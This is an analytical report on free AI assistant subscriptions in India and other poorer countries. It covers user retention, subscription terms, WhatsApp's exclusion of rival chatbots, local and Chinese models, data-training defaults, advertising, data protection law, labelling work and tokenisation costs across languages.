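Airtel's free year of Perplexity Pro was the first of the large Indian offers to open and the first to close, so it provides the earliest evidence about whether free access forms a habit. Begeek's *En Inde, le pari fou de Perplexity commence enfin à payer* (2026) reports estimates from Sensor Tower, a research firm that tracks app use. Indians downloaded the Perplexity app 5.9 million times in July 2025, more than in the first half of that year. They downloaded it 56 million times in the seven months the offer was open, then 3.3 million times in the next six.

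| Period | Monthly users of the app in India |
|---|---|
| January–June 2025, before the offer (average) | 2.6 million |
| July 2025, when the offer opened | 8.9 million |
| October 2025, the peak | 22 million |
| July 2026, six months after the offer closed to newcomers | 14 million |

Perplexity therefore lost a little over a third of its users after the peak but still had more than five times as many as before the offer. It gained 19.4 million monthly users and kept 11.4 million of them, or 59%. The offer almost certainly caused the gain. Appfigures, another tracking firm, estimates that Perplexity's daily downloads rose from about 11,200 to nearly 223,000 in the offer's first week, while downloads of ChatGPT and Claude stayed roughly flat.

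Abe Yousef, an analyst at Sensor Tower, called continued use resilient. But July 2026 is too early to tell whether use will last after the free year ends, because each customer's year began on the day they activated it. Only about a tenth of the downloads during the offer came in July 2025, so if people activated at about the time they installed the app, roughly nine in ten still had free Perplexity Pro at the end of July 2026.

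The number of Perplexity users fell from 22 million to 14 million. Most of those who left could still have used the paid version for free, so many of them had evidently not formed a strong habit of using it. The 14 million who stayed had not yet had to decide whether it was worth paying for. The largest groups of free one-year subscriptions did not end until the autumn of 2026.

### What Perplexity's revenue shows

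Perplexity's Indian revenue has also risen. Between February and mid-August 2026, in-app purchases were about 60% higher than when the Airtel offer was open, according to Begeek. From 18 July to 12 August, just after the first free years ended, daily revenue was 9% higher than in the previous 30 days.

Some of the 60% rise would be expected after any giveaway ended. Until January, Airtel customers could get Perplexity Pro free, even if they would have been willing to pay for it. After that, new customers had to pay.

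The amounts are also tiny. Appfigures puts Perplexity's net monthly revenue from its Indian mobile app at $70,000 in December 2025 and $156,000 in July 2026. Perplexity Pro costs $17 a month, and app stores generally keep 15% to 30%. If the July revenue all came from monthly subscriptions at that price, the app had about 11,000 to 13,000 subscribers. That is fewer than one in a thousand of its 14 million users, far below the 5% that Tarun Pathak of Counterpoint thought would be significant. Most of those users could not yet be expected to pay, so this isn't a fair measure of how many eventually will.

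The revenue estimates also can't show how many people chose to pay, because the free subscriptions renewed automatically for users who had a payment method on file. If 1,000 people are charged $17 when their free year ends, Perplexity takes in $17,000 whether 100 of them forgot to cancel or 900 did. Sensor Tower cannot tell who forgot from who wanted to continue, or separate former Airtel users from other customers. Renewals in the second and third months would be more informative, since many people who had forgotten the subscription would cancel once they noticed the charge.

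Estimates based on app-store purchases may also err in the other direction. Business Today reported that Perplexity demanded card details through its own billing system. If the company charges those cards directly, the estimates would miss the renewals.

### The dispute over card details

By December 2025, Perplexity had begun asking Airtel users for a payment method, when some were only a few months into their free year. According to Business Today (2025), the company told users by email that the change would "protect the program for legitimate users". Perplexity presumably meant to protect it from people who claimed several subscriptions or resold them. The company also told users that their subscriptions would renew automatically unless they cancelled.

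Airtel, however, told Business Today that its terms had not changed and that users would not be charged by default when the free period ended. Both statements could be true for users who never added a card, but those users lost access to Perplexity Pro. Shiv Putcha of GSMA Intelligence, the mobile industry's research arm, said the change was either false advertising or a revision made midway "because the numbers didn't add up". He thought Airtel was still responsible because the users were its customers. Pathak thought the change helped Perplexity identify the people most likely to pay, but added that many Indians avoid giving card details because they fear they will forget to cancel.

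OpenAI was more open about its terms, so people who signed up could at least know what they were agreeing to. Deccan Herald (2025) reported when the offer began that ChatGPT Go's free year required payment details and automatic payment from the first day.

Both arrangements may still conflict with India's 2023 consumer guidelines on dark patterns, which are interface designs that mislead or pressure people. The guidelines' definition of a "subscription trap" includes forcing someone to provide payment details or authorise automatic debits to get a free subscription. India's consumer protection authority does not appear to have acted against either company. Banking rules require that customers get a notice at least 24 hours before a recurring charge to an Indian card, which should reduce accidental renewals if people read it.

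### ChatGPT Go's first renewals

The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT Go ended on 4 November 2026, a day after Business Today's *Your free ChatGPT Go year may end soon* (2026) warned subscribers. OpenAI has not published how many people renewed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) summarises an interview that month with Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business. Singh said that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January. He also described turning users into paying subscribers as a challenge.

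OpenAI offered some subscribers who tried to cancel a rate of ₹99 a month, which suggests that it expected many to leave, or at least wanted to find out what price would keep them. Kanchwala notes that the company has not said whether this was a deliberate retention offer, a test or a regional promotion. A subscriber who accepts the rate for three months and then leaves pays ₹297 in total, less than the normal price of one month.

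OpenAI can also afford to lose subscribers as long as they keep using ChatGPT. More than 50 brands were due to advertise to Indian users on the free tier and Go when ads arrived in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India*. A person who cancels Go and returns to the free tier still sees those ads, so their habit of using ChatGPT may be worth more to OpenAI than their renewal. The free tier is now close enough to Go that few users would feel locked in.

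### How hard it is to switch

Lock-in means that the difficulty of leaving a service outweighs the benefit. With a messaging app, the difficulty is mostly that the user's family and friends still use it. An assistant works equally well for someone whose friends all use a different one, so this kind of lock-in hardly applies.

People can also try a second assistant without giving up the first. Downloads of ChatGPT held steady in India while Perplexity's grew about twentyfold, which suggests many people added Perplexity without replacing ChatGPT. Regular use of several assistants seems less common. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, reported in late 2025 that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users also visited another leading assistant. Its data came mainly from the United States, where most people pay for their own subscriptions, so the share could be higher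 in India.

Chat history is fairly easy to move. ChatGPT users can download an archive of their conversations, and Google lets Gemini users export theirs. An assistant's memory is mostly notes about the user that the program adds to the model's input. The user can ask for a list of those notes and paste it into a rival assistant. In March 2026 Google added tools for importing both memories and chats from other assistants into Gemini, and Anthropic has a similar tool for memories. These companies have a commercial reason to help users switch to their assistants, but nothing obliges them to make it easy to leave. India's 2023 data protection law, unlike an earlier draft, includes no right to move personal data from one company to another.

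The Jio offer creates a more ordinary kind of lock-in. Google AI Pro came with two terabytes of storage, more than a hundred times the 15 gigabytes in a free Google account. Someone who fills it with family photographs over 18 months must pay, delete files or move them when the subscription ends. Google stops accounts over their limit from receiving email and may delete their contents after two years. A cheaper storage plan would be enough for most people, but they would then be paying Google because of a free offer, even if they no longer used Gemini.

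#### Defaults

A service that is already installed or selected has an advantage over one people must look for. The best evidence comes from web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), the economists Hunt Allcott, Juan Camilo Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment with American desktop users. When Google users had to choose a search engine, almost all chose Google again, and Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The economists paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted then preferred to keep it. They also changed some users' default to Bing, and many of those users did not switch back, apparently because they gave the setting little attention.

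The experiment found two reasons why people stay with a service someone has introduced them to. Some try it and find they like it, which benefits them. Others never get round to switching. The Airtel offer resembles the paid trial, because customers had to claim it and open a separate app. Many of those who stayed presumably found Perplexity useful, but many others stopped using it.

Meta's assistant is closer to a changed default, since it is built into WhatsApp and users cannot remove it. Nikhil Pahwa of MediaNama told the news site Rest of World that Perplexity was not a household name like ChatGPT or Gemini and lacked the distribution Meta AI had through WhatsApp, according to an article carried by Scroll.in. On that view, Perplexity, a small company, used the Airtel deal to buy some of the reach Meta already had.

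### WhatsApp's rule on chatbots

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of the system that businesses use to exchange messages with customers on WhatsApp. From 15 January 2026, companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant could no longer use it. An airline could still run a chatbot that rebooked flights, but ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had to leave, while Meta AI remained available. OpenAI said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT through WhatsApp.

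Meta said the assistants put a heavy load on a system built for businesses to serve their customers. This may be true, but charging for the load would have dealt with it. The ban also removed Meta's rivals from the app that many people in India, Brazil and much of Africa use for most of their messaging. It affected new users most, because someone with an old phone, little storage and a cheap data plan that includes WhatsApp had been able to talk to ChatGPT without installing anything.

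Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the terms while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own case the same month. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, followed with its own order on 12 January 2026, three days before the deadline, after complaints from Luzia and Zapia, two companies whose assistants reached most of their users through WhatsApp. A court suspended CADE's order at Meta's request, but CADE's tribunal upheld it in March. The Italian and Brazilian orders were interim measures, which let authorities stop conduct before they have proved a violation. Small developers might not have survived the years that a full case takes.

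Meta then let rival assistants back in for a fee in both the EU and Brazil. In Brazil, the fee was about six US cents for each message the assistant sends. A person who gets ten answers a day would cost the developer nearly $19 a month, about four times the Indian price of ChatGPT Go. Computing an answer costs far less. In late 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged business customers about three hundredths of a cent for 500 words of text. A free assistant could hardly survive paying Meta's fee, so being let back in at this price is not much better than being excluded.

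India has more WhatsApp users than any other country, but its competition authority does not appear to have challenged the rule. A challenge would be easier because the authority already found in 2024 that WhatsApp was dominant in smartphone messaging, when it fined Meta over the app's privacy policy. Nobody has yet made such a finding about an assistant, which makes the operators' bundles harder to challenge.

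The rule may also apply to charities. GiveDirectly's all-purpose assistant in Rwanda is close to what Meta prohibited. A maths tutor such as Rori has a narrower purpose, but Meta reserved the right to decide what counts as general-purpose. This is a risk for anyone planning a public service on WhatsApp.

### Withdrawn and blocked services

The argument for sovereign AI relies partly on the fear that a foreign provider will cut off a country's access. The clearest Indian case involved office software. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, a few days after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Russia's state oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara. The refiner had broken no Indian law, and the United States had not sanctioned it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and moved its email to an Indian provider, and Microsoft restored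 the services within about a week.

The case shows that a company can lose a service because of a decision by a government with no authority over either the customer or the supplier's headquarters. It also shows that a large customer with good lawyers can get the service back quickly. A village school using a free assistant would have no contract to enforce.

AI developers have withdrawn service more broadly for political and legal reasons. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and in July 2024 it began blocking software developers in China who had been using its models anyway. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies, wherever they operate, that are majority-owned by firms from China and certain other countries. Neither decision affected India or most other poorer countries, but their governments may reasonably worry about what would happen if relations with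 Washington deteriorated.

Chip supplies are open to the same pressure. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced AI chips most countries, including India, could buy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Even a country with its own models would have been affected, because it would have needed American-designed chips to train and run them.

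Users' own governments have also cut off access. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in 2023. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's Grok in January 2026 after people used it to make sexualised images of women and children without consent. Both restored access within about a month, once xAI promised safeguards. Building a national assistant does not protect users from this kind of block, and may make it easier to impose. These interruptions were short, and other assistants remained available throughout. A country whose people use several foreign assistants is much less exposed than one that relies on a single supplier.

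### Indian, African and Latin American models

A local model would reduce dependence only if people used it. Projects in poorer countries have so far produced usable models at low cost, but no assistant with anywhere near as many users as ChatGPT or Gemini.

| Model | Made in | Starting point | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | India | Trained from scratch | 105 billion |
| BharatGen Param2 | India | Trained from scratch | 17 billion |
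| N-ATLaS | Nigeria | Meta's Llama 3 | 8 billion |
| Sunflower | Uganda | Alibaba's Qwen 3 | 14 and 32 billion |
| Latam-GPT | Chile, with partners across Latin America | Meta's Llama 3.1 | 70 billion |

Sarvam AI, which is building a national model for India's government, had a poor start. In May 2025 it released a model adapted from one by the French developer Mistral, and an investor pointed out that it had been downloaded only 23 times in two days, though that count left out anyone who used the model through Sarvam's own service. Sarvam then trained two models from scratch, with about ₹1 billion ($11 million) in computing subsidies, and presented them in February 2026. In Sarvam's own tests, the larger model matched or beat some bigger open models from a year earlier. That is a good result for the money, but the model is still well behind the assistants that Indians can already use for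 free.

BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has government backing of about ₹9.9 billion, nearly a tenth of the IndiaAI Mission's budget. Its Param2 model covers 22 Indian languages and is meant mainly for developers and public agencies.

Institutions may be a better market for these models than the general public. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, uses Sarvam's speech technology on its own servers, so nothing residents say needs to be sent elsewhere. For that job, control matters more than matching ChatGPT at writing essays. A government that wants to be able to keep essential services going could reasonably start with institutions and let people choose their own assistants.

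Chile's national AI centre led the development of Latam-GPT on a budget of about $550,000, far too little to train a model of that size from scratch. The team instead took Llama, whose parameters Meta had published, and trained it further on Latin American text. Like Param2, Latam-GPT is a base for others to build on and has no popular chat app of its own. Developers in Nigeria and Uganda used the same method to build N-ATLaS and Sunflower for local languages.

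Adapting a foreign model makes a country less dependent than using a foreign assistant does. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so Latam-GPT would still work if Meta objected to it. But its makers cannot count on getting a better version from Meta. Meta launched its new flagship model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the parameters, so projects that started with Llama may have to stay with an ageing model or find another supplier.

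### Chinese open-weight models

That supplier is increasingly likely to be Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their licences mostly allow commercial use. Singapore's government-backed programme for South-East Asian languages built a 2025 version of its model on Qwen, after earlier using models from Meta and Google. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That gap probably matters little for homework, letters and most everyday questions.

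Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek's free chat app was two to four times as popular in Africa as in other regions, partly because it has no subscription fee. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI and has an interest in drawing attention to Chinese competition, but the pattern is plausible. An African user of the app depends on a company in China much as a ChatGPT user depends on one in the United States. Users can remove that dependence only by running the model locally, which requires suitable hardware.

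The hardware needed to run a model depends mainly on memory, which has to hold every parameter. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming graphics card. DeepSeek's 2025 models have 671 billion parameters and need about 336 gigabytes at the same precision, so they require a server with several specialised chips.

India rents such chips to start-ups, universities and other approved users at a subsidised average of about ₹65 an hour. At that price, running a server with eight of them around the clock costs roughly ₹374,000 a month, about as much as 940 subscriptions to ChatGPT Go. A university with 20,000 students could offer its own assistant for less than ₹20 per student a month, before paying the staff who maintain it. One server would be slow at busy times, and students would already have free ChatGPT on their phones.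 But the university would have a fallback if a foreign company changed its terms. In a country without subsidised chips or reliable electricity, the same server would cost several times as much, and the free foreign app is likely to remain the only assistant most people can get.

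## What users give in data

After a year, the developer of a free assistant may hold hundreds of a user's conversations. Critics see those conversations as what users really give in exchange for the service. How much data a user gives up depends largely on settings that few people change.

### From a question to a training set

A student in Nagpur who gets Google AI Pro free through Jio might photograph her mother's blood test and ask Gemini in Marathi what the numbers mean.

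Indian mobile operators must verify a customer's identity before activating a SIM card, and they must keep call and connection records for at least two years. So Jio already has these details about her, and knows roughly where her phone is and what she spends on it. When she opens Gemini, Jio can see that her phone is exchanging data with Google, but encryption hides her question and photograph.

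Google receives both. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), it also collects details of her device, subscription and general location, which it stores as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. If she has given the mobile app permission, Google can also collect her contacts and her call and message logs.

Google keeps a Gemini chat for 18 months unless the user picks another period, and may train models on it. Human reviewers read some chats, rate Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before outside reviewers see it, but this may not remove a name printed on a blood test in the chat. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

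A Gemini user can turn off a setting called Keep Activity. Google then holds her new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless she sends feedback. But new chats no longer appear in her saved activity, and Gemini can't work with some other services, including Google's office apps. Even with the setting off, Google can still turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

ChatGPT users give up less by refusing to let their chats be used for training. OpenAI trains on chats from personal accounts by default, but users can switch this off for new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If they later click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer, however, OpenAI may still use the entire conversation for training. Perplexity also lets people opt out and keep the main features, but it cannot remove data it has already collected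 for training. With any of these assistants, deleting a chat does not change a model already trained on it.

Meta AI gives users the least control. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found no clear way to stop Meta from training on chats and no fixed limit on how long it stores them (*User Privacy and Large Language Models*). Facebook's policy since December 2025 also covers what users tell Meta AI about other people (Naidu 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*), so the assistant's records can include people who have never used it.

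| Assistant | Trains on personal chats by default | How to refuse | How long it keeps chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | Opt out in settings | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Yes | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months by default, up to three years if reviewed |
| Perplexity | Yes | Turn off AI data retention | No period stated on its data help page |
| Meta AI | Yes | No clear route | No fixed limit |

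Other companies may also learn about a chat, because many chatbot websites contain trackers, small programs from advertising or analytics firms that read parts of a page and send them elsewhere. A tracker may pick up the title that the assistant has given the conversation, such as "Blood test results for diabetes".

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) examined 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 and found that 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also sent the user's email address. The researchers tested websites from the United States and accepted every cookie request, so their results may not hold for phone apps, which most Indians use.

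### Personal and business accounts

King and colleagues read 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six train on users' chats by default, including Anthropic, which had asked for permission until it announced a change in August 2025. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot because the company's written policies did not mention AI training. Four of the six appeared to train on chats from children. However, a developer may use far fewer chats than its policies permit.

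OpenAI does not train on data from business accounts unless the customer agrees, and Perplexity never trains on data from its Enterprise accounts. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system, in which organisations get privacy automatically and individuals have to ask for it.

The free subscriptions in India are all personal plans, so upgrading gives users no extra protection from having their data used for training. An Airtel customer with Perplexity Pro had the same default training setting as someone on Perplexity's free tier.

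The Leaflet also raised the concern that Perplexity passes users' questions to other companies' models. This is less worrying than it sounds because OpenAI treats companies that connect to its models as business customers and does not train on what they send unless they opt in. Perplexity says its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others rule out training on Enterprise data, but on its help page it makes no such promise about personal accounts.

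Few users opt out of having their data used to train AI. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had done so. The paper's analysis of privacy policies from 11 developers in five countries suggests one reason. The policies were about 54% longer than those for older kinds of software and required a college reading level. They were also in English, which most Indians do not read at that level, if at all.

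### What passes between operators and AI companies

When a customer claims a free subscription, the operator must tell the developer that the customer qualifies. It could send a one-time code that reveals nothing else, or the customer's phone number. The companies have not published these details or their contracts.

The Secretariat reported that Airtel does not sell personal information but may share it with affiliates and partners. It could not establish whether this included what people ask an assistant. AZB & Partners described continuous data-sharing between operators and AI providers but cited no document that shows it. The firm also warned that a bundled assistant could reach photographs and call records. Gemini can, but it gets them from the phone with the user's permission, whichever network the user is on.

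Nobody has shown that Jio sees its customers' Gemini chats or that Google sees Jio's call records. Both companies would have commercial reasons to combine their data, and a privacy policy that allows sharing with "partners" could permit this.

### Advertising

Some developers also use conversations to sell advertising. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and said they would help pay for free and cheap access (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). The ads reached India that August.

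OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains how the company chooses which ads to show. It uses the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, past chats, memories and the ads they have clicked or hidden. Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks, but do not see anyone's chats. People on the free tier can remove the ads if they accept fewer messages and give up tools such as image generation. Go subscribers do not have this option, so an Indian user who starts paying for Go when the free year ends will still see ads.

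Advertisers also send information to OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), they can share records of what people buy, which helps the company measure whether ads work. OpenAI may also receive these records in India, but there is little evidence for this. Its *Politika e privatësisë* (2026), an April version of its general policy for countries outside Europe, contains no such clause, but it predates the Indian ads.

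OpenAI's internal target for advertising revenue in 2026 was $2.4 billion, according to PPC Land (2026). ChatGPT passed a billion weekly users in August, so the target works out to about $2.40 per user. The figure is probably much lower for users in India, because advertisers pay more to reach people with more to spend. A Go subscriber in India pays about $54 a year, as much as the ad revenue from 22 average users. Neither source of revenue will cover OpenAI's costs soon. The company had an operating loss of $12.3 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion in the June quarter, according to figures in Outlook Business.

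Google says it does not use Gemini chats to choose ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people type or say to Meta AI to help choose the ads and posts they see on its apps, and they cannot opt out (Borbon, 2025, *Meta to use your AI conversations for Ads, with no opt-out option*). Someone who asks about a family holiday may later see hotel ads on Instagram. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it would not put ads inside the chats.

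Proton, a company that sells privacy software, says the change does not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Users in India, Brazil and Nigeria have no such exemption.

### Do companies want Indian-language data?

A stronger version of the complaint is that companies pay for free access in order to collect conversations in Indian languages. This is plausible because models have much less text to learn from in Marathi or Odia than in English, and chats contain things that websites mostly lack, such as how people mix Hindi and English, what they want to know, and whether an answer satisfied them. The developers' terms allow them to train on all of it.

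But the offers look poorly designed for this purpose. The free tiers were already collecting such chats, and ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users in India by February 2026. A free upgrade adds training data only if it leads people to chat or upload more. Jio began with young customers on unlimited 5G plans, who are probably more likely to write in English than the average Indian. Perplexity made similar deals in Germany and Japan, whose languages are well represented online. It also relies heavily on models that other companies train.

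Google's treatment of speech is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Recordings of Indian languages are valuable because many people would rather talk than type and accents and dialects vary so much. Yet Google does not use voice recordings from Gemini to improve its services unless the user opts in. By default, it uses transcripts of spoken chats, which don't capture the speaker's accent.

Companies can also buy language data directly. Google funds Project Vaani at the Indian Institute of Science, which aims to record about 150,000 hours of speech from every district in India and publish it for anyone to use. Karya, a non-profit in Bengaluru, pays people at least $5 an hour to record and check speech. If an hour of finished audio took four hours of work at that rate, 150,000 hours would cost $3 million in pay, about the list price of 7,600 of the 18-month subscriptions that Google gave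 away through Jio. The subscriptions cost Google less than their list price, and scripted recordings cannot replace real questions, but a company that mainly wanted language data would have cheaper ways to get it.

The terms of the offers suggest that future income was a stronger motive than data. OpenAI required a payment card and automatic renewal, which a company that only wanted chats would not need. Such a company would also have little reason to discount the subscription for people who try to cancel, as Kanchwala described, since most of them would probably keep chatting on the free tier.

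Market share, later subscriptions and advertising therefore explain the offers better than a desire to collect language data does. The conversations are probably a useful by-product. Internal company documents or figures on how many Indian-language chats are used in training could change this assessment. No developer publishes those figures.

### Data protection law

#### India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act became law in August 2023, but the government did not issue the rules needed to apply it until November 2025. The provisions that create a Data Protection Board took effect immediately. Rules for consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw permissions, followed in November 2026. The main duties to users start in May 2027 under the published timetable.

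From then on, a company that relies on consent will need it to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", shown by a clear affirmative action. It must let users choose to read the request in English or any of 22 Indian languages. Leaving on a training setting that was on by default does not look like a clear affirmative action. Developers could reply that users agreed when they accepted the terms, or rely on a separate provision for information that people volunteer for a stated purpose. The Board will probably have to decide.

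The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child. Companies will need a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data, and may not track children's behaviour or target ads at them. OpenAI accepts users from the age of 13 and says it does not show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, but it would still need their parents' consent. Fines go up to ₹500 million (about $5.6 million) for most breaches and ₹2.5 billion for poor security.

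These protections will begin after all of Airtel's free Perplexity subscriptions and the earliest free Gemini subscriptions through Jio have ended. A company that obtained consent before the new duties begin may keep using the data until the user withdraws consent, as long as it sends a proper notice as soon as reasonably practicable. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so it probably would not require a developer to retrain a model.

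The Act could, however, settle the question about operators, because users will be able to ask a company which other firms it has shared their data with and what it shared. An Airtel customer who makes this request might learn more than journalists and lawyers have so far.

#### Brazil

On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data or be fined R$50,000 (about $9,000) a day. The case concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram, not conversations with an assistant. The ANPD objected that Meta had explained the change to its terms badly, made it hard for users to refuse, and included children's posts without proper safeguards.

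Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil for several weeks. On 30 August, the country's data protection authority (ANPD) lifted its ban on Meta training AI on users' data, after the company agreed to notify users, simplify the objection form and leave out data from under-18s. Meta still did not have to ask adults before training on their posts. It launched its assistant in Brazil in October. The case shows that a regulator in a middle-income country can get better terms within two months, though users temporarily lost the AI features.

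#### Africa

African authorities have also acted against large technology companies, though apparently not yet over training AI on users' chats with assistants. Nigeria's competition and consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million in July 2024 over WhatsApp's handling of personal data, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. The commission found, among other things, that Meta gave Nigerians less control over their data than it gave Europeans. The same reasoning could apply to Meta AI's advertising terms, which differ between regions in a similar way.

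In 2023 Worldcoin, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, gave Kenyans about $50 in cryptocurrency for letting it scan their irises. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the scans, finding that it had not properly assessed the risks and had induced people to consent with the promise of payment. A free assistant is a weaker inducement than cash, and a chat is less permanent than an iris scan. But if courts elsewhere adopted this view of consent, developers could find it harder to argue that exchanging a free service for data is fair.

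### Paid data work

People in poorer countries also supply data as paid work. They label images, record speech and rate models' answers, and these ratings affect how an assistant behaves everywhere. Unlike users, they are paid and know they are producing something for an AI company.

The pay can be very low. In January 2023 *TIME* reported on Kenyans who labelled text for OpenAI through an outsourcing company called Sama. They read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture to help OpenAI build a filter for such material. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and workers took home between $1.32 and $2 of that. Some said the work had caused them lasting mental distress. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, that its fee also covered offices and managers, and that counselling was available.

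The work is also insecure. Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, shut down in Kenya in March 2024 with little warning, and people who had relied on it lost their income. They were freelancers, so they had no right to notice or severance pay.

In India, the software association Nasscom estimated that about 70,000 people worked in data labelling in 2021. The market was worth about $250 million, or roughly $3,600 per worker per year before the employer's costs and profit, and most of the revenue came from the United States. Karya shows that better terms are possible. Its minimum of $5 an hour was nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage when *TIME* profiled it in 2023, and workers receive a further payment if it sells their data again. Karya limits how much each person can earn so that more people get a turn, which makes the work a useful supplement but not a career.

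### Extraction or exchange

In an exchange, both sides know roughly what they are giving and either can refuse, even if one side gains more. Extraction means taking something valuable from people who do not know it is being taken or cannot reasonably refuse, and keeping most of the benefit. The theory of data colonialism describes the entire relationship between users and data companies as extraction, but the assistants differ enough to judge each one separately.

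The way Perplexity and ChatGPT collect training data is fairly close to an exchange, because users can refuse and keep the free subscription. The companies lose little data if only 7% of people refuse. Gemini users who refuse lose useful features. Meta AI's use of chats for advertising is the closest to extraction, because people cannot opt out and the assistant is built into an app that many of them need.

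Researchers could easily test how well users understand that they are trading data for free access. They could ask a few thousand Jio and Airtel customers whether the developer may train on their chats, then show them the setting and count how many switch it off. The default would be close to what people want if nearly everyone left it on, but half switching it off would mean that developers rely on users not knowing about the training or the setting.

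The value of the chats is harder for outsiders to measure. A developer could train two versions of a model, one without conversations from India, and compare them on Indian and other tasks. A negligible difference would mean users had given up some privacy but little of commercial value. If the chats made the model much better at Marathi, it would matter whether Marathi speakers could still afford the model after their free year.

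Data work needs a different test because the workers have agreed to a price. The Kenyan labellers took part in an exchange in the narrow sense, but people with few other job options have little power to bargain. Their contracts, their share of the client's fee and the treatment available to those harmed by the work would show how fair the bargain was.

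## How well assistants work in local languages

A free assistant is less useful to people whose language it handles badly, which was a serious problem for most people in India and Africa in 2023. Since then, the leading models have come close to their English performance on school-style questions in widely spoken languages such as Hindi and Swahili. They have done noticeably worse in Yoruba, and probably even worse in smaller languages. There is much less evidence on how well they handle speech, dialects and the mixture of languages in which many people write.

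### Training text and test questions

A language model learns a language mainly from written text, and most languages have little of it online. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Hindi has several hundred million speakers but makes up only about 0.2% of the archive, and Swahili makes up about 0.01%. Researchers call languages like Swahili low-resource, which means they have little digital text or speech for a model to learn from.

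Much of what a model learns in one language carries over to others, so the shortage matters less than one might expect from these figures. After training on thousands of English pages about malaria, a model can usually explain the disease in Hindi, if it was also trained on enough Hindi to write it well. But it cannot carry over facts that nobody has written down in English, such as how a district office in Odisha handles land records.

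Developers also tend to fix the weaknesses that their tests reveal, and many multilingual tests are translated from English. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), which presents tests for Indian languages, warns that translation may not suit questions about local knowledge or cultural context. MMLU, the English exam behind the best-known multilingual tests, includes many questions on American law and history. Researchers at the Canadian company Cohere found that 28% of its questions required knowledge of a particular culture, and that 85% of those involving geography were about North America or Europe. Part of a model's high score in Telugu can therefore come from answering questions about the United States. Garbled translations also lower the scores of models that handle the language well.

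### Tokens, cost and speed

The same message also takes more tokens in some languages than in others. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary. The developer builds it by repeatedly merging characters that often occur together in a sample of text, so a common English word usually becomes one token. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that rare characters remain as bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and can take two or three tokens each. A word in a script that is rare in the sample can therefore need more tokens than it has letters.

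*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counts tokens in 2,009 sentences from a professionally translated collection. With the tokeniser that OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, the average sentence takes 26 tokens in English and 41 in Hindi. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports 1.22 tokens per word in English and 1.87 in Swahili for the same collection. If the Swahili translations have as many words as the English originals, the average Swahili sentence takes about 40 tokens.

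| Average tokens for the same sentence | GPT-4's tokeniser | GPT-4o's and GPT-5's tokeniser |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26 | 26 |
| Swahili (estimate) | 53 | 40 |
| Hindi | 126 | 41 |
| Marathi | 133 | 47 |
| Odia | 329 | 131 |
| Santali, in its own Ol Chiki script | 336 | 358 |

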